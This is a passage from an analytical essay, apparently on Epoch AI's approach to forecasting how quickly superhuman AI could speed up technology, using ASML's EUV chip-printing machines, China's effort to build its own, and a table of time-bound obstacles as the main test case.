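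Epoch AI's example is Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology after a year or two. Epoch AI doesn't claim that this is wrong, but proposes that researchers pick one technology, define it exactly, state what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimate how long the work would take. The only public example of this it could think of was Binder's solar system. It regards fruit flies as weak evidence because nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI.

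Engineers have sometimes worked out what a technology could do well before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse. Even after Tsiolkovsky showed that spaceflight was possible, no rocket reached space for another 41 years.

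### A test case: printing chips

Chip-making suits this kind of test because one type of machine, made commercially only by the Dutch company ASML, prints the finest circuits on silicon. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. Wilkinson's boring machine met a similar need for Watt, but far more workshops could have copied it. Each EUV machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML needed nearly two decades to get the technology into commercial use in 2019, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

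For the AI, assume as many copies as anyone wants, each as good as the best human engineers, but only today's robots.

ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise that capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30 per cent increase for 2028, to between 105 and 110. At 30 per cent growth a year, output doubles in 2.6 years. To keep up with an economy that doubled every year, ASML would have to make 130 machines in 2027 and 260 in 2028.

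ASML does not lack money. It made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its planned expansion still won't fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

Part of the delay is caution. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that ASML must hire staff, expand factories and order parts long before it delivers anything, and its customers' forecasts may change in the meantime. A rich buyer could remove much of that risk by paying in advance, as Apple did when it contracted to buy Canon's copier engines. Intelligence might help arrange such a deal, but ASML's suppliers would still need time to expand.

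China's attempt to build its own EUV machine gives some idea of how much adding engineers can shorten the work. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block sales to China, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine there. Huawei coordinates the Chinese effort, which involves thousands of engineers, according to Asia Times. According to TrendForce (2025), which relays a Reuters report, the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. In early 2025 it completed a prototype that produced EUV light but had made no working chips as of that December. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the official target for chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

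The Chinese team would need five years to get from a prototype to a chip, even though it already knew such a machine could work. Suppose 70 per cent of that time went on thinking, and AI made the thinking instant. The remaining work would still take 18 months, and it would produce a first machine, not a factory that could make hundreds. The example has limits, because China could not buy freely from ASML's suppliers, and a few thousand engineers are a poor guide to what millions of AIs could do.

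The shortage would also hurt some parts of an industrial explosion more than others. Chip factories can upgrade the EUV machines they already have. ASML can make about 130 older deep ultraviolet immersion machines a year, and robots that weld or dig may not need the most advanced chips. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not slow his automated economy much. But in a shortage, paying ten times as much for a machine doesn't help until somebody can build another.

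### Where thinking helps and where only time does

Nobody has tried most of this, so the entries below are judgements.

| Obstacle | What more intelligence could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling robots | Most of it | Collecting experience of physical work |
| Making robots in quantity | Finding cheaper designs | Each round of factory building |
| Power supply | Designing lighter systems | Transport and construction |
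| Designing an EUV machine | Much of the analysis | Building and testing prototypes |
| Engineers' unwritten know-how | Some, by hiring them or choosing experiments well | Training, and running the experiments |
| Specialised suppliers | Finding them and agreeing terms | Expanding their workshops |
| New chip factories | Planning and fault-finding | Construction, then months to make the first chips |
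| Export bans | Little, beyond better lobbying | Waiting for governments to change their minds |

The right-hand column could change, because an inventor can sometimes replace a slow step instead of speeding it up. Edison, for example, designed his system to need less copper, which was expensive. An AI might find a way to print fine circuits without EUV machines, which would be extremely valuable. But the new method would need its own prototypes and suppliers, so the AI would gain only if getting those in place took less time than waiting for ASML's machines.

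Better software would help sooner, because it lets existing chips do more without a new factory. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore limit the number of AIs and robots working at once more than the intelligence of each.
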